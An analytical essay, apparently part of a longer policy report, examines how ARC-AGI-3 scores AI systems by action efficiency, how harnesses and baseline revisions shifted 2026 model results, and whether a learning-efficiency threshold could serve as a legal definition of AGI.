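For each level that an AI completes, the examiner divides the human baseline by the number of actions the AI took and squares the result, subject to a cap. An unfinished level scores zero. The score for a game is the average of its level scores, each weighted by its level number. The final score is the unweighted average of all the game scores. ARC Prize calls this measure Relative Human Action Efficiency.

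Suppose a game has five levels, one fewer than the real minimum, and an AI completes four of them:

| Level (= weight) | Human baseline | AI's actions | Ratio | Ratio squared | Squared ratio × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 5 | 40 | Not completed | – | 0 | 0 |
| Total: 15 | | | | | 4.75 |

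The score is 4.75 divided by 15, or about 32%. The AI finished 80% of the levels, and without squaring it would have scored 43%. Perfect play on the first four levels would have raised its score only to 10/15, or 67%, because the last level carries a third of the weight.

Counting actions can change which system ranks higher. In the 2025 trial, which used an earlier version of the score without squaring, the agent Blind Squirrel completed 13 levels in 109,108 actions and scored 6.71%. Another agent, Fluxonian, completed five levels in 11,890 actions and scored 8.04%. ARC Prize added squaring in March 2026, which increases the penalty for trial and error.

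Later levels carry more weight because a player can win an early level without understanding the game. Claude Opus 4.7 completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while playing on the false assumption that clicking teleported its character. The second level required it to push objects and match shapes, and it never recovered. The game has seven levels, so the first is worth at most 1/28 of the total, or 3.6%. Opus 4.7 scored 2.04% for the game.

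To save money, ARC Prize planned to stop an AI on any level once it had used five times as many actions as people need. An AI that finishes just before the limit gets about 4% of the credit for that level.

momom2, a pseudonymous online critic, argues that the metric is close to a binary test of whether an AI matches the best human, and that it leaves no room to measure superhuman performance. The first point is overstated, since an AI that needs 40% more actions than the baseline still gets about half the credit. The second is right. Because of the cap, an AI that needs half as many actions as people gets the same score as one that needs a tenth as many. If a legislature wanted to ban systems that learn several times as efficiently as people, it would have to use the raw action counts, because the score cannot show such a multiple.

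### Where the cap applies

At launch, no level could score more than 100%. The formula in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper caps the ratio at 1 and then squares it, but squaring first would give the same score, since 1 squared is 1. The order began to matter in April 2026, when ARC Prize raised the cap to 1.15. Capping first would now let a level score up to 132%, because 1.15 squared is about 1.32.

ARC Prize appears to apply its cap of 1.15 after squaring the ratio, so an AI reaches the cap by using about 7% fewer actions than the human baseline. Under the current rules, a level "can receive at most 1.15", and the release notes for ARC Prize's software refer to a per-level *score* cap of 115%. The rules also describe the cap as "1.15x human baseline", which sounds like a limit on the ratio before squaring.

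A separate limit stops a game's total from exceeding what perfect play on the completed levels would earn, so extra credit on one level can only make up for weakness on another. Suppose the AI in the example reached the cap on levels 1 to 4. If the cap applies after squaring, the AI could take up to 47 actions on level 5, where the human baseline is 40, and still score 100% for the game. If the cap applies before squaring, it could take up to 67. Under either reading, ARC Prize's statement that a score of 100% means matching the human baseline on every level is not quite accurate.

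### How the human baseline changed

The same revision, dated 14 April 2026 in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), changed the human baseline. At launch, the baseline was the second-best player on each level. It is now the middle player among those who completed the level, or the slower of the two middle players if an even number completed it.

ARC Prize gave two reasons for the revision. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice blindly, and the wrong choice could rule out the shortest route, so under a strict baseline they could lose points through bad luck. ARC Prize also raised the cap because, under the old one, a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still scored less than 100%.

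Changing the baseline can roughly double an AI's score even if the AI learns no faster. Suppose ten people complete a level in 12, 14, 15, 17, 18, 20, 23, 26, 30 and 41 actions. The old baseline is 14 and the new one, the sixth-lowest count, is 20. An AI that takes 40 actions scores 12% under the old rule and 25% under the new one.

The effect is smaller when few people complete a level. If only two or three do, the upper median is the second-best player, so the baseline stays the same. This applies to the last level in five of the 25 public games. The revision therefore made scoring more lenient on early levels but didn't change the baseline on some of the hardest and most heavily weighted ones. On those levels, the AI is also compared with an unusually capable group of humans, because the median only counts people who finished the level.

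The new rules do not appear to have changed the ranking of the models tested at launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, which describes the original rules, reported 0.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 0.26% for GPT-5.4, 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.00% for Grok 4.20. The version of the paper dated 20 April, six days after the revision, gives the same scores, but it probably carries them over without recalculating them. Its formula still uses the second-best player, although a later passage names the upper median as the official baseline. ARC Prize put the net effect of the revision at half a percentage point for both people and AI, and a gain of that size would have more than doubled every launch score.

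A recalculation could have changed the order, since models that completed different levels would have gained different amounts. But the order already meant little because the gaps were so small. Perfect play on the first level of a six-level game earns 1/21 of that game's score, which adds 0.087 percentage points to the total across 55 games. Gemini led GPT-5.4 by little more than that, and GPT-5.4 led Opus 4.6 by far less. ARC Prize also runs each test only once, so there are no repeated runs to show how much of a gap is due to chance.

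### What counting actions leaves out

Only moves that a player sends to the game count as actions. An AI can reason for any length of time between moves, and its computing time, cost and electricity don't affect the score. ARC Prize considered measuring such resources but chose actions because examiners can count them the same way for people and machines. Fewer actions also mean less data and, in games where a wrong move can be fatal, less risk. The choice is consistent with Chollet's formula, which also leaves out computation.

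The scoring does allow a system to substitute computation for experience. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes an experiment, outside the official rules, in which the model could write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote programs that modeled the guards' patrols and planned routes. Such a program can try any number of moves on its own copy of the maze without any of them counting as actions. ARC Prize treats the results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, which the human participants did not have.

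GPT-6 Astra's best official run cost $18,817, or about $342 per game. Human participants received roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses, and ARC Prize estimates that the energy their brains used would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. These figures aren't strictly comparable, since the price of a model also covers hardware and the participants' fee paid for their time. ARC Prize's testing policy limits spending to $10,000 per run, but all the published GPT-6 Astra runs on the semi-private games cost more than that. ARC Prize reports cost beside the score, but a threshold based on the score alone would ignore it.

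Action counts also measure more than learning, because players use actions both to find out how a game works and to carry out a plan once they know. Suppose a person takes 10 actions to work out a level and an AI takes 20. If carrying out the solution takes each of them another 5 actions, the totals are 15 and 25, and the AI scores 36%. If it takes another 40, the totals are 50 and 60, and the AI scores 69%. The AI needed twice as much exploration as the person in both cases, but it scores higher on the level with the longer solution. ARC Prize estimates how few actions a player who already knows a game would need, so it could subtract that number and score the exploration alone, but the official score uses the total.

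## What have AI systems scored, and does it show fast learning?

AI systems took about four years to go from 20% to 75% on the first version of ARC-AGI. On the third version, they went from below 1% to almost 100% in under six months. It is hard to tell how much of this improvement comes from faster learning, because a model can do well at an unfamiliar game either by working it out quickly or by already having knowledge that applies to it.

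### The puzzle versions

The first contest on ARC-AGI-1, in 2020, drew 913 teams, and the winning program solved about 20% of the private puzzles. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, the program searched by brute force for a combination of simple, hand-written grid operations that fitted the examples. Most solvers worked this way for the next three years. Language models that answer without first reasoning did poorly, and still did in March 2026.

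Scores jumped once models began to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's model o3 scored 75% at $200 per puzzle and 88% at more than $1,000. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) compares the 75% result with that of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which matched it about a year later for 49 cents per puzzle. Both models got the same few examples, so the 400-fold drop in price came from using computing power more efficiently. Their sample efficiency, as far as this test can measure it, was the same.

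AI systems took less time to make progress on ARC-AGI-2. In December 2025, nine months after its release, ARC Prize listed Claude Opus 4.5 as the best commercial model, with a score of 37.6%. The startup Poetiq did better by wrapping Gemini 3 Pro in software that made it check and revise its answers. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that this raised the model's score from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31.

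By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on version 2. Ten models were tied at 98.5% on version 1, so scores on that version no longer separate the leaders. Systems that run without an internet connection have caught up too. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Yi-Chia Chen's entry scored 91.25% in the 2026 competition on version 2's private puzzles. The previous year's winner scored 24%.

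### Six months of ARC-AGI-3

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, no leading model scored above about 0.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and later that month Claude Opus 5 set a record of 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In early September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one test setup and 99.9% in another.

The setups differ in their *harness*, the software around a model during a test, which controls what the model can remember and which tools it has. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every model, while its Provider Adapter uses the memory features each company built for its own models.

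| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The Standard scores for the last three models come from Faisal. ARC Prize's results page shows only the higher figures, not which harness produced them. The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 presumably comes from the Provider Adapter, since the model's Standard score is lower. The page also lists 99.1% for another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon.

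ARC Prize called GPT-6 Astra's results a major milestone and meaningful progress toward generalization, but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". It had also said at launch that a perfect score would not prove that a system was an AGI. Unlike much of the real world, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect.

### Why one model gets several scores

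In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The private reasoning it produces before each reply is lost after every move. The Provider Adapter preserves that reasoning in a form ARC Prize cannot read. When the record of the game grows too long, the adapter also condenses it into a summary, a step called *compaction*.

In July, OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness made GPT-5.6 Sol work out each game afresh on every move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the model could see at most about 42 frames, but one level of the public game vc33 takes about 50 moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning between moves and turned on compaction, the model's score on the public games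 rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

OpenAI has an interest in the higher score. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that a single setup without company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. But ARC Prize's own tests of GPT-6 Astra later showed that memory settings greatly affect scores, and it now publishes both scores.

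Those tests covered six levels of *reasoning effort*, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it replies:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that GPT-6 Astra did far better with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. With no reasoning effort, there should be little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the adapter's benefit may come from a fuller record of the game. The adapter runs were also cheaper, at $17,000 to $23,000 each versus $26,000 to $50,000 in the Standard harness.

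In the Standard harness, the model scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. This may be because the model keeps its visible replies but loses its private reasoning. With no reasoning effort, it has to do its thinking in the replies, while at low effort it would do some of that thinking in private. Each score comes from a single run, so chance may also play a part. If lost reasoning explains the gap, a low Standard score partly reflects poor note-taking.

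The Provider Adapter seems better for measuring how fast a system learns, because ARC Prize's human participants also remembered what they had seen and thought between moves. OpenAI uses the same two features in ChatGPT and in its programming tool, Codex, so they were not designed for these games. ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness puts all models under equal conditions, and that a future AGI should be able to cope with them. The choice affects the ranking. GPT-6.2 Astra comes first with the Provider Adapter, but Claude Fable 5.2 leads it by 11 points in the Standard harness.

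Other harnesses supply a strategy as well as a memory. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Schema, which has the model write a game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened in the game so far, and plan its moves inside the program. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.4% on the 25 public games with Schema, compared with 13.3% and 38.3% without it, using the same weights each time.

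The highest of those figures is somewhat inflated. Schema replayed any game that scored below 80 at a higher reasoning effort and kept the better result. Its designers could also study the public games beforehand. Such harnesses can transfer badly to other games. ARC Prize hired researchers to build some around three public games and tested them on the rest. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another.

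In Chollet's terms, a strategy that people write into a harness is part of what the system knows before it starts. Schema's result shows that GPT-5.6 Sol can learn the games when someone gives it a method for investigating them. GPT-6 Astra's scores are more impressive in this respect, because neither of ARC Prize's harnesses gave it such a method.

### Half as many moves

GPT-6 Astra's run at maximum effort with the Provider Adapter gives the most direct comparison with people. ARC Prize found that the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The official score leaves out most of this advantage because the score for each level is capped.

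That baseline leaves out anyone who failed the level, so a typical person would score below it. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. If that estimate roughly holds for the private games too, GPT-6 Astra beat the typical participant even in the Standard harness.

The leading models tend to either fail to understand a game or understand it and then play about as efficiently as a person. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected models to eventually solve the games but still need many more moves than people, as brute-force programs do.

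However, an AI can use fewer moves than a person and still learn more slowly, because the count also includes the moves spent carrying out a plan. Suppose a person takes 10 moves to work out a level and then 40 to complete it by a roundabout route. An AI that takes 15 moves to work it out and then plans a 20-move route uses 35 moves in total, compared with the person's 50. GPT-6 Astra is good at planning, so some of its advantage probably comes from better routes. The average of 51.7% is therefore weak evidence that the model learns twice as fast as people, but decent evidence that it doesn't need long periods of trial and error.

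### Knowledge from training

Unlike Chollet's formula, an ARC-AGI score makes no deduction for priors. A model that practised on a million similar games during training might recognize the mechanics of a new one within a few moves, and it would get the same credit as a model that had to discover them.

There is good reason to suspect that training helped on the two puzzle versions. The best-known sign is that Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC-AGI's color code unprompted. Chollet and colleagues believe that this kind of exposure improves scores but say they cannot measure by how much. They also argue that reasoning models do well only where their training covered the subject and their answers can be checked. Grid puzzles meet both conditions, so a high score on them does not guarantee success in subjects where one is missing.

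Comparing scores across versions suggests the same thing, though not conclusively. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9%. On ARC-AGI-3, they scored 2.6% and 72.4%. If ARC-AGI-2 measured a general ability to learn from little experience, we would expect two models with such similar scores on it to be closer on ARC-AGI-3. Practice may have inflated Inkling's score on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Alternatively, exploring a game may be a separate ability from finding a rule in examples, or the two models may have played ARC-AGI-3 in different harnesses.

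The clearest case of learning with few priors is CompressARC, a much weaker system that won third prize for papers in ARC Prize's 2025 competition. It is a network with only 76,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For each puzzle, it starts from random values and trains for about 20 minutes on one graphics card, using only that puzzle's grids. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 4% of those in ARC-AGI-2.

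CompressARC's network has some built-in assumptions about grids, which count as priors. But it isn't trained on any other puzzles, so all other information about a rule must come from the puzzle it is solving. On a leaderboard, it ranks far below every leading commercial model. Chollet's formula would narrow that gap, and might reverse it on some puzzles, because it would lower the commercial models' scores for everything relevant in their training. Nobody can calculate the result, but the example shows that a ranking by ARC-AGI score is not a ranking by learning efficiency as Chollet defined it.

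### Using a rule in five ways

A correct answer also may not show that a model has learned the intended rule. Earlier work with ConceptARC, a 2023 set of ARC-like puzzles, found that models can produce correct grids by relying on unintended shortcuts. Other times, models identified a plausible rule but failed to carry it out. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, then asked whether models can use a rule for anything besides filling in the answer grid.

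They took the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. For each one, they had a program that makes new examples of the rule and another that checks answers. The models saw the usual examples and then had to do five things:

- write a computer program that carries out the rule
- judge whether each of five new pairs of grids follows the rule, with all five judgments correct
- invent a new pair that follows it
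- repair a pair that breaks it, without changing too much
- work backward from a finished grid to a possible starting grid

The five models were MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All predate GPT-6 Astra by at least several months. They solved 63% to 89% of the puzzles in the standard format, but passed all five of the new tests on only 21% to 58%. Each model's score dropped by 25 to 52 percentage points.

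Part of that drop is arithmetic, because a model that passes each of five unrelated tests 90% of the time will pass all five only 59% of the time. The models did better than this kind of calculation predicts, since a puzzle that is easy in one format tends to be easy in the others.

Beger and colleagues retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had previously passed everything. Asking one question in each of the five formats exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, while asking five questions in a single format exposed one in 20.2%. Without the format in which the model invents a new pair, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. This suggests that much of GPT-5.4's trouble on these puzzles was inconsistency between attempts, and that a specific inability to transfer a rule to a new use mattered less. GPT-5.4 passed 185 puzzles in one full run and 188 in another, but only 146 in both.

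The paper also reports that models often contradict a rule they have stated correctly. When a model's program was right but its answer in another format was wrong, the two agreed only 21% of the time. This is weaker evidence of inconsistency than it seems, because a wrong answer would rarely agree with a correct program. Each test also began in a new conversation, so the model had to infer the rule again without seeing its earlier program.

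The team made 50 new puzzles by hand, and the models passed all five tests on these only 1% to 8% of the time. Developers could not have trained on the new puzzles, so the low scores could mean that familiarity had helped the models with the old ones. But the new puzzles were also harder, between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 by the team's estimate, and the experiment can't separate the effects of familiarity and difficulty.

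There is also no human result to compare with the 1% to 8%. Two or three team members tried each new puzzle in the standard format, and the team kept it if at least one of them succeeded. The team did not time anyone, run a formal study, or include the five new tests in this check. Many people who can solve an ARC puzzle could not write a Python program for its rule, and some would surely misjudge at least one pair in five.

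To save computing power, the team generally ran the models at low reasoning effort. That may matter a lot for some models, since GPT-6 Astra's Standard score on ARC-AGI-3 was 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum. PotARCin is good evidence that high ARC-AGI-1 scores overstated how reliably the models of early 2026 had grasped the rules. It is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which it did not test.

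### Signs of learning during the game

ARC-AGI-3 addresses some of these doubts better than the puzzle versions do. Later levels reuse a game's rules in new combinations, so a player can't get far on a single lucky or shallow guess. The private games mostly use different mechanics from the public ones, so training a model on the public games, or on thousands of copies of them, would not cover most of the test.

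However, a developer could train on a much wider range of invented games. ARC Prize wants to exclude models specially prepared in this way from its official scores, but it tests commercial models through the companies' servers, which the *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls a black box. The semi-private games could also leak from those servers.

The prize competition avoids that risk by using a separate set of games. Faisal reported that Tufa Labs won it in 2026 with 72.56%, using a system that can run offline. High scores in the competition are therefore unlikely to depend on having seen the test games. They could still reflect preparation, because competitors build their systems for exactly this kind of game.

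GPT-6 Astra's working notes are more direct evidence. While playing the public game s5i5, the model recorded how far a central hub had turned, how long several moving parts were, and where to click to rotate or extend them. It then wrote out the order in which to change them. In another game, it tracked the turn number, its position, the direction it faced, and whether it was carrying anything. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but found these unusually precise and compact.

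The notes show that GPT-6 Astra built up a description of this particular game and used it to plan, which is learning in the ordinary sense. A model replaying a memorized solution would have little use for such notes. They can't show how much the model already knew about hubs, levers and mazes of this kind.

Chollet distinguishes knowledge from learning ability, and training can improve either. Suppose OpenAI trained the model on many invented games. If the model learned mechanics that reappear in the private set, its training supplied priors, and the score overstates its learning efficiency. But the model could also have become better at exploring, testing guesses and taking notes, which would be a gain in learning ability that the score should include. Both kinds of training would reduce the number of moves, and the model may well have gained some of each.

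One way to tell them apart is to test whether the advantage persists on a different kind of task. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, makes a similar point in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He accepts that the model builds symbolic descriptions of unfamiliar games and calls the results impressive, but says the key question is how robust the ability is. He expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

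GPT-6 Astra did clearly worse than people on TuringSpace's click-and-drag puzzles, so its advantage over people doesn't extend to every small interactive puzzle. The result may reflect poor vision rather than slow learning. Like ARC-AGI-3, the TuringSpace puzzles require a player to act and watch what happens, but they depend much more on eyesight and physical intuition, whereas a model can read ARC-AGI-3 as a table of numbers.

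ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will test whether a system can come up with new ideas, not just find the rules a designer has built into a game. Chollet has said that AGI will have arrived when no one can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. The near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 show that its tasks are no longer hard for AI, but the results on TuringSpace show that other tasks that are easy for people still are.

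## Does measuring learning remove the problem of uneven abilities?

A performance threshold can leave a powerful system legal because of one lasting weakness, such as miscounting objects in a photograph. Under a learning threshold, the weakness would matter only if the system could not overcome it quickly. A model that miscounts today but could learn to count from a few dozen examples would still be a fast learner. The law would use one measure of learning instead of a long list of tasks.

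Goldfeder and colleagues make this argument by separating definitions of AGI based on what a system can do from those based on what it can learn. Defining AGI by what it can do requires testing it on an ever-growing set of tasks, which they call a "Sisyphean endeavor" because there is no end to possible skills. A definition based on learning has an obvious measure, which is how fast the system adapts to something new.

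Employers care less about what a recruit doesn't know than about how long the recruit will take to learn it. In the interview in which Sutskever described his superintelligent 15-year-old, Patel guessed that new staff at Sutskever's company become productive within about six months. A regulator could likewise give less weight to what an AI can't do than to how long it would take to learn it.

### Jaggedness as a symptom

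The *ARC-AGI-3* paper goes further and treats jaggedness as a sign that a system is not a general learner. If reasoning models do well only on subjects that their training covered and where a computer can check the answers, their abilities will look like "jagged intelligence". According to the paper, human reasoning does not depend on knowledge of the subject in this way. The paper defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system that met this definition would have no lasting weak spots in the skills humans can learn.

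This explanation fits the models' strength in mathematics and programming, but it fits spatial puzzles less well. A program can easily check whether a sofa has made it around a corner, yet GPT-6 Astra solved far fewer of the TuringSpace puzzles than people did. ARC Prize could reply that the model had too little training on such puzzles. That may be right, but then having checkable answers only means that a developer could train a model to do well on a task.

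The paper also predates GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize found that the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, but the model still fails at things most people find easy. It may not be a general learner, in which case a high score on ARC-AGI-3 does not show that a system is one. Or it may be able to close its remaining gaps quickly with some practice. Supporters of a learning threshold need the second explanation to be true, but counting the model's current failures can't show that it is.

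Human learning is uneven too. Chollet wrote in 2019 that people's inborn assumptions determine "what categories of skills we can acquire". His examples include shape-packing puzzles, which people can barely do in four dimensions. People look like general learners mainly because the usual list of tasks consists of things people can learn. The ARC definition uses the same list when it refers to "any skill a human can" acquire.

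### Who chooses the tasks?

Chollet's formula averages over a set of tasks with subjective values, so a drafter who adopted it would have to choose and weight tasks, as the drafter of a performance threshold does. The list of tasks could be shorter, because it would need to cover kinds of learning rather than every skill.

*Towards A Measure Of General Machine Intelligence* (2021), an early attempt to put similar ideas into practice, still relies on a list of tasks. It represents the solution to each task as a diagram of connected steps, and estimates how unfamiliar a new task is by comparing its diagram with the most similar one from the system's training. This gives a usable substitute for generalization difficulty, which nobody can calculate. But the comparison covers seven domains, including scheduling jobs, searching Google, replying on Telegram and playing YouTube videos. Learning all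 seven quickly would show that a system learns small automation jobs quickly, but a legislature would want to know much more.

Legg and Hutter tried to avoid the choice by covering every computable environment, and wrote that their measure did not depend on subjective criteria. However, the weight it gives each environment depends on the programming language, or *reference machine*, used to describe the environments. They accepted that changing the reference machine could alter how agents compare, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machines were simple.

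*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves how large the effect can be when the reference machine is contrived. The paper starts with any fixed way of behaving that a computer can follow, such as always pressing the left button. It then constructs a weighting dominated by a world that stops all rewards forever once an agent does anything else. Changing the weighting can bring the button-presser's score as close as desired to the maximum. It can also push the score of AIXI, the supposedly ideal agent, as close as desired to the minimum. The proof shows that even a measure that covers every computable task depends on somebody's choice of weights, although no legislature would adopt weights this contrived.

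Aguilera Briones points out that defining AGI as "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks and what conditions, and that the answers largely settle whether a system qualifies. The same would be true of "learns faster than the average human". A company whose system learned physical tasks slowly, for example, would have a reason to ask for more physical tasks to be included.

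### Average, minimum or share

Suppose a law divides learning into four types of task and sets a typical person's efficiency at 1 for each. One AI system scores 2 on every type. Another scores 8 on one type and 0 on the other three. Both average 2, but the first system's lowest score is 2 and the second's is 0.

Researchers have described the same problem for skill. *Extended Intelligence* (2022) compares an agent that succeeds fully at one task and fails another with an agent that half succeeds at both. If the tasks are weighted equally, the two agents are rated equally intelligent. A survey, *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025), describes a real agent with a respectable overall score of 43.1% that scored 61.3% on tasks in an online forum but only 14.6% on managing website content.

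Now add a third learner, which scores 8 on three types and 0 on the fourth. If the law sets its limit at 1.5 times human efficiency, the result depends on how it combines the four scores:

| Rule | All-rounder (2, 2, 2, 2) | Specialist (8, 0, 0, 0) | Learner with one gap (8, 8, 8, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of at least 1.5 | 2: banned | 2: banned | 6: banned |
| Minimum of at least 1.5 | 2: banned | 0: legal | 0: legal |
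| At least 1.5 on three of the four types | 4 types: banned | 1 type: legal | 3 types: banned |

An average prevents any single weakness from exempting a system. It also bans the specialist, which makes sense if the specialist learns to design viruses eight times as efficiently as a person, but not if it learns to compose music that efficiently. The main drawback is that the result depends on how the drafter divides and weights the types. If the drafter splits one of the types that the specialist can't learn into three, there are six types and the specialist's average falls to 1.33, which makes it legal even though it hasn't changed. If the drafter instead keeps four types and gives double weight to the specialist's strong one, its average rises to 3.2. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) warns that without some measure of how evenly a system succeeds, an average "changes arbitrarily with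 the sampling of tasks".

The scope must also be the same for every system. If a law averaged scores over only the tasks each system can learn, the specialist's average would exclude its three zeros and rise to 8, four times the all-rounder's.

The minimum score doesn't depend on weights, and it comes closest to the idea of a system that can learn anything. But using it brings back the loophole in the performance threshold, since a developer could keep the third learner legal by making sure it never learned the fourth type of task. It would also give a regulator little warning because, as Fourati (2025) notes in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, a minimum rises only when the weakest score does. The other three scores could rise from 2 to 200 without affecting it.

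As a compromise, Fourati uses averages that penalize weaknesses more heavily. The ordinary average of GPT-5's ten domain scores is 58% by Fourati's count. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, is 16%, and the stricter harmonic mean is 0%. Fourati's preferred measure, which averages over a range of such means, is 24%.

However, the 16% depends heavily on a technical choice. GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. If he had used 1%, the result would have been about 39%. A test of learning would have the same problem whenever a system learned nothing on one of the tasks, and a company near the legal limit would have a strong reason to dispute the replacement number.

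The third rule, a required share of task types, allows a few gaps but doesn't let one extraordinary strength make up for general weakness. It resembles a proposal by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarizes. They object to the sharp line between "narrow" and "general" in Google DeepMind's scheme and rank AI agents on five levels by the breadth of tasks the agents have mastered. An agent at the second level has mastered one family of related tasks, such as board games, while one at the fifth can do everything people can do with their minds.

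But a required share is the same as *q* in the performance threshold, except that it applies to learning instead of skill. The legislature would have to choose the share and decide what counts as one type. If the legislature divided the third learner's weak type into three, that learner would pass on three types out of six instead of three out of four, and a 75% rule would no longer cover it.

ARC-AGI-3's capped average works much like a share, because great speed in some games can't make up for failing others. If each type in the example were a quarter of the games, the all-rounder would score 100%, the specialist 25% and the third learner 75%. A capped average therefore suits a ban on broad learners better than a plain average, though it can't show how many times more efficient than humans a system is.

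### How fast and how far

Evenness alone would not work as a threshold either. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) describes a measure of generality that is highest when an agent solves every task up to some level of difficulty and none beyond it. By this measure, an agent that stops at difficulty 2 is as general as one that stops at difficulty 5, although the second is more capable.

Learning efficiency has a similar problem, because a fast learner may stop improving early. Suppose one system reaches a skill of 60 out of 100 after ten hours of practice and then stops improving. Another needs 30 hours to reach 60 but reaches 95 after 200 hours. If the test sets the required skill at 60, the first system is three times as efficient. If the test requires 90, only the second system ever passes, so only its efficiency can be measured.

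Chollet defines a system's *potential* as the highest skill it can reach on a task with the best possible practice. He treats potential as separate from intelligence and argues that comparing two systems' efficiency makes little sense when they end up at very different skill levels. He proposes comparing them at a fixed skill level instead, which for a comparison with people would be that of a human expert.

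That is reasonable for research, but it leaves out much of what worries supporters of a ban. A system that learns to match human experts and then stops improving would get the same score as one that matches them equally fast and then far surpasses them. Chollet's other formula, for the best level a system can reach, includes potential but combines it with efficiency in a single number. If task value and generalization difficulty are equal, a system that reaches 60% skill using one unit of knowledge and practice scores the same as one that reaches 90% using one and a half units.

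People learn fast but have a fairly low ceiling in some fields. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history, can't beat a modern chess program, and that writing such a program isn't particularly hard. A law based only on sample efficiency would likewise rank people above OpenAI Five, even though OpenAI Five won.

A statute could deal with this by requiring both a learning speed and a skill level. The definition of Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence already includes a skill requirement, because the system must learn to *exceed* people, although its official measure is speed alone. Requiring a skill level would bring back part of the performance threshold, since somebody would have to define superhuman skill for each type of task.

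### When a sample can stand for the whole

The best reply to these objections is that a test need not cover every task if learning ability is general. Doctors can judge a person's fitness from a few exercises without watching them play every sport. Chollet also uses fitness as a comparison: results on tests of running, swimming and sit-ups would correlate, and their common factor would roughly match what people mean by fitness. People's scores on different mental tests also correlate, and they help predict success at other mental work. If the same is true of AI systems, a few dozen unfamiliar tasks could represent thousands of others.

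This reply would also make the choice of rule much less important. The all-rounder in the example scores 2 whether the rule takes its minimum or an average with any set of weights, and dividing a type into three doesn't change that. The task list causes problems only for systems that learn some things much faster than others.

The argument for a learning threshold therefore depends on an empirical premise: *an AI system that quickly learns the unfamiliar tasks in a test will also quickly learn the other tasks that matter, including kinds that the test leaves out.*

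Random sampling can't replace this premise. A large random sample would give a good estimate of a system's average even if its learning were very uneven, but drawing one requires a list of all the tasks that matter, which the learning measure was supposed to make unnecessary. Random samples also often miss small gaps. If a system cannot learn 1% of tasks, a random sample of 55, the number of semi-private games in ARC-AGI-3, will miss the gap 58% of the time. The ARC-AGI-3 games are also all turn-based puzzles on a grid rather than a random sample of human work, so using them to predict how fast a system would learn surgery or persuasion relies entirely on the premise.

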